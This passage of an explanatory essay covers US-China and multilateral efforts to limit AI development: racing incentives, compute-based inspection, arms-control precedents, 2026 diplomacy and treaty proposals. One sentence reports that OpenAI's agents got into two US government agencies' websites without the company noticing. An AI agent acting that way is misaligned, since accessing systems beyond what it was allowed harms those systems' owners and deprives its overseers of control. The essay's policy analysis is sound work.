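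The choice between the models depends largely on how dangerous AI is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if the AI stays under control and −15 if it causes a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected value of racing alone is 5 − 20*p*. Someone who puts *p* at 1% values racing alone at 4.8 and faces a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who puts it at 10% values racing alone at 3 and faces the stag hunt in the table. Landemore and Tang's reading is therefore right if a rushed system is quite likely to escape control, and wrong if the danger is remote.

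The prospects for an agreement also depend on how long a lead would last. Trump has said that whoever reaches superintelligence first will gain a permanent advantage. If that made racing alone worth 10, cheating would be worth 10 − 8*d*, where *d* is the chance of being caught, and inspectors would have to catch more than three-quarters of cheating to deter it. Countries usually keep agreements because they will need each other's cooperation again, and a permanent advantage would also remove that reason.

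Nobody knows the true values, and the two governments may hold different beliefs. If Xi Jinping saw a stag hunt but thought Trump saw a prisoner's dilemma, Xi would expect Trump to race and would have reason to race too.

### What could inspectors check?

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much equipment. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies have used widely since 2023, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size takes

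10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need some 29,000 chips. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a building that size, and the local electricity company knows who is paying the bill. Newer chips reduce the number needed, but the largest training runs have also grown well beyond 10²⁶ operations.

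Inspectors could also count chips at the factories that make them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But American export controls make such a count less useful, because they push China to make its own chips, which no foreign supplier can count. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it may buy, while it tries to build its own.

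Knowing where the chips are isn't enough to tell what they are being used for, because the same data centre can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would give a record of the whole training run to inspectors, who would repeat short pieces of it to check that it matched the fingerprints. A secret run would leave fingerprints that matched no record. For this to work between rival states, the chips would have to resist tampering by the government that owned them, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

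Evaluators inside the companies could see much more, including how much AI was being used to build its successors. Amodei calls putting them there the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI development. But if rival states inspected each other's companies, inspectors with that much access could also be spies. American evaluators at Anthropic would not reassure the Chinese government, and the US government would hardly let Chinese evaluators in.

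Better training methods are the hardest thing to check. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later with 1.25 × 10²⁵. A fixed limit on computing power would let capabilities keep rising, so negotiators would have to keep lowering it. Each reduction would make the limit harder to enforce, because smaller training runs need fewer chips. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 H100 chips for 100 days, few enough to fit in one room.

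### What have arms inspections achieved?

Inspections have worked best on weapons that are large and slow to build. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other country. The inspections ended in 2001. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of having developed a forbidden missile in the meantime.

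Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have a mixed record with countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. In the 1980s they visited the sites that Iraq had declared but missed its secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Even detecting a violation is of little use if other countries can't agree on a response. The inspectors' measurements in 1992 suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, but the country still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

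Inspectors confirmed that by July 2023, members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But inspectors could count only the weapons that governments declared or that they found themselves. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes after joining in 2013, but international investigators later blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017.

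The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped found it, then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and the two uses look much the same from outside.

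A data centre that draws as much power as a town is about as easy to find as a missile factory, so inspectors could probably enforce a high limit on the size of training runs for some years. Research into better methods is harder to monitor because, like biological research, it needs little space and the same work can be harmless or dangerous. A treaty that banned all work towards superintelligence would therefore be much harder to verify than one that limited large training runs.

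The comparison with weapons understates the difficulty of agreeing to limits in two other ways. A limit on AI would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies, whereas missiles earn no revenue. The 1987 treaty also took six years to negotiate, long enough for a proposed limit on computing power to become badly out of date.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

In September 2026, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A summit in Washington later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The next day, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and talk again in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).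 The leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If that usage spreads, anyone drafting a treaty on superintelligence will have to define the word carefully.

A channel for reporting AI incidents could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither the US nor China has said publicly who will staff it or what should happen after an alert. The channel will also be useful only if governments themselves learn about incidents. Görgen reports that OpenAI did not notice its agents getting into the websites of two American government agencies, and that outside researchers discovered it.

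Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation that might stifle it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, in China's official account, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account mentions no specific safety mechanism. Xi's position is easier to take than Trump's because a country that is behind loses less from a joint slowdown.

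The summit's main result on AI was a pledge about its use in war. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which is a much weaker rule, because a drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither agreement includes inspections.

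That same week the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as a test of the improved relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The UN, Britain and the Geneva conference

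The UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence every year but don't recommend policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups. Neither can restrict a company or a state. The panel could still make an agreement more likely, because whether a country sees a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. American and Chinese officials may find it easier to accept the panel's estimate of the danger than each other's, or Anthropic's.

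Britain has a more ambitious plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham, the prime minister, presented the country in September as an honest broker. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, to which both the United States and China belong. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

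- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four directly limits how fast AI may advance. The first could do so indirectly, if governments decided that nobody can reliably step in once AI is building its own successors. The UK AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. The G20 works by consensus and can't make binding law, so Trump's opposition to global rules could reduce the compact to general principles. A weaker compact would also matter inside Britain, where the government is putting the international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's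 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, British companies may have neither an international agreement nor a domestic law to follow.

A November conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, showed how requiring consensus can delay a binding agreement even when many countries want one. Midway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

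The conference did open a path towards an agreement, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Talks had begun in 2014, so even this step took 12 years. Willing countries could also write their own treaty, as they did for landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that one. A similar treaty on frontier AI would leave out the United States and China, which build nearly all of it.

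| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Legally binding? | Limits the pace of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Agreed, details unpublished | No | No |
| US–China pledge on military AI | Announced | No | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Set up | No | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | Undecided | Not directly |
| Geneva rules on autonomous weapons | Talks to continue | Undecided | No |
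| Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights | Open for signature since 2024 | Yes, for countries that ratify it | No |

### Proposals for a treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in registered facilities. The threshold is low so that a hidden cluster of that size could do little harm. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing AI systems.

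The agreement would also forbid research that makes superintelligence easier to build or the limits harder to check. This ban would deal with the problem of better methods, but it would have a serious drawback, because governments would have to watch scientists as well as machines, and authoritarian ones could use that as an excuse for surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

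*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year ban on superintelligence, enforced by an international body. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a milder measure, an agency like the IAEA that would inspect and audit the most capable projects. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), signed by more than 200 prominent people, is more modest still. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things that AI must never do or be used for. With less than a month left before that deadline, the G20 had not started formal negotiations even on the Manchester Compact's broader principles.

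These proposals would slow AI by very different amounts. A ban on letting AI control nuclear weapons would barely affect AI companies' plans, while a limit of 10²⁴ operations would stop them from training any new frontier model. People who support "a treaty" may therefore want very different limits.

### What would a limit cost?

Limits on AI could keep today's leaders ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967, and India, which considers the treaty unfair, has always refused to join. AI limits would similarly leave American companies first, Chinese companies second and everyone else as their customers. Görgen complains that governments of poorer countries are already excluded while AI companies and Washington decide who will have authority over the models. Negotiators could offer those countries cheap access to AI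 and a share in running the inspections, but the nuclear treaty made a similar promise about peaceful technology, and many of its members think the nuclear powers have not kept it.

Delaying AI could also lead to more deaths. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease, so if he is right, a year's delay might result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Whether someone should support it therefore depends on how large they think the danger is. The delay would cause fewer deaths if a treaty exempted medical AI, and it would have no benefit if researchers wasted the extra time.

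Cheating is a danger even with good inspections, because democracies may find it harder to cheat than their rivals do. American companies have employees who speak to reporters and shareholders who sue. A secret Chinese project would face fewer leaks, so the same inspectors might catch American violations more often than Chinese ones. This is a reason to insist on strong verification, and perhaps to begin with a limit whose violation would do little harm.

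### Is an agreement between governments democratic?

Diplomats are unelected and usually negotiate in private, but in a democracy they work for elected leaders, and a formal treaty goes to the legislature. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve one. Voluntary pledges need no such vote. Congress did not vote on what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI, and the public learned of it largely from a television interview. Governments often prefer pledges because they are quick, but a binding treaty would give voters more control and more protection.

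Burnham wants the future of AI to be "shaped by elected governments serving the public". An effective agreement would have to include the Chinese government, which did not win a competitive election. Even if the US Senate approved a treaty with China and Xi signed it, the Chinese people would not have consented to it.

Americans could still have good democratic reasons to sign a treaty. People should have a say in the risks that others impose on them, and some of those risks come from laboratories in China, where American voters have no influence. A treaty with inspections would give them a little influence. It would also give Chinese people some protection from American companies, although they would have no say in the treaty.

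An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave out about four-fifths of humanity. Almost every country could vote on an agreement at the UN, but Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion.
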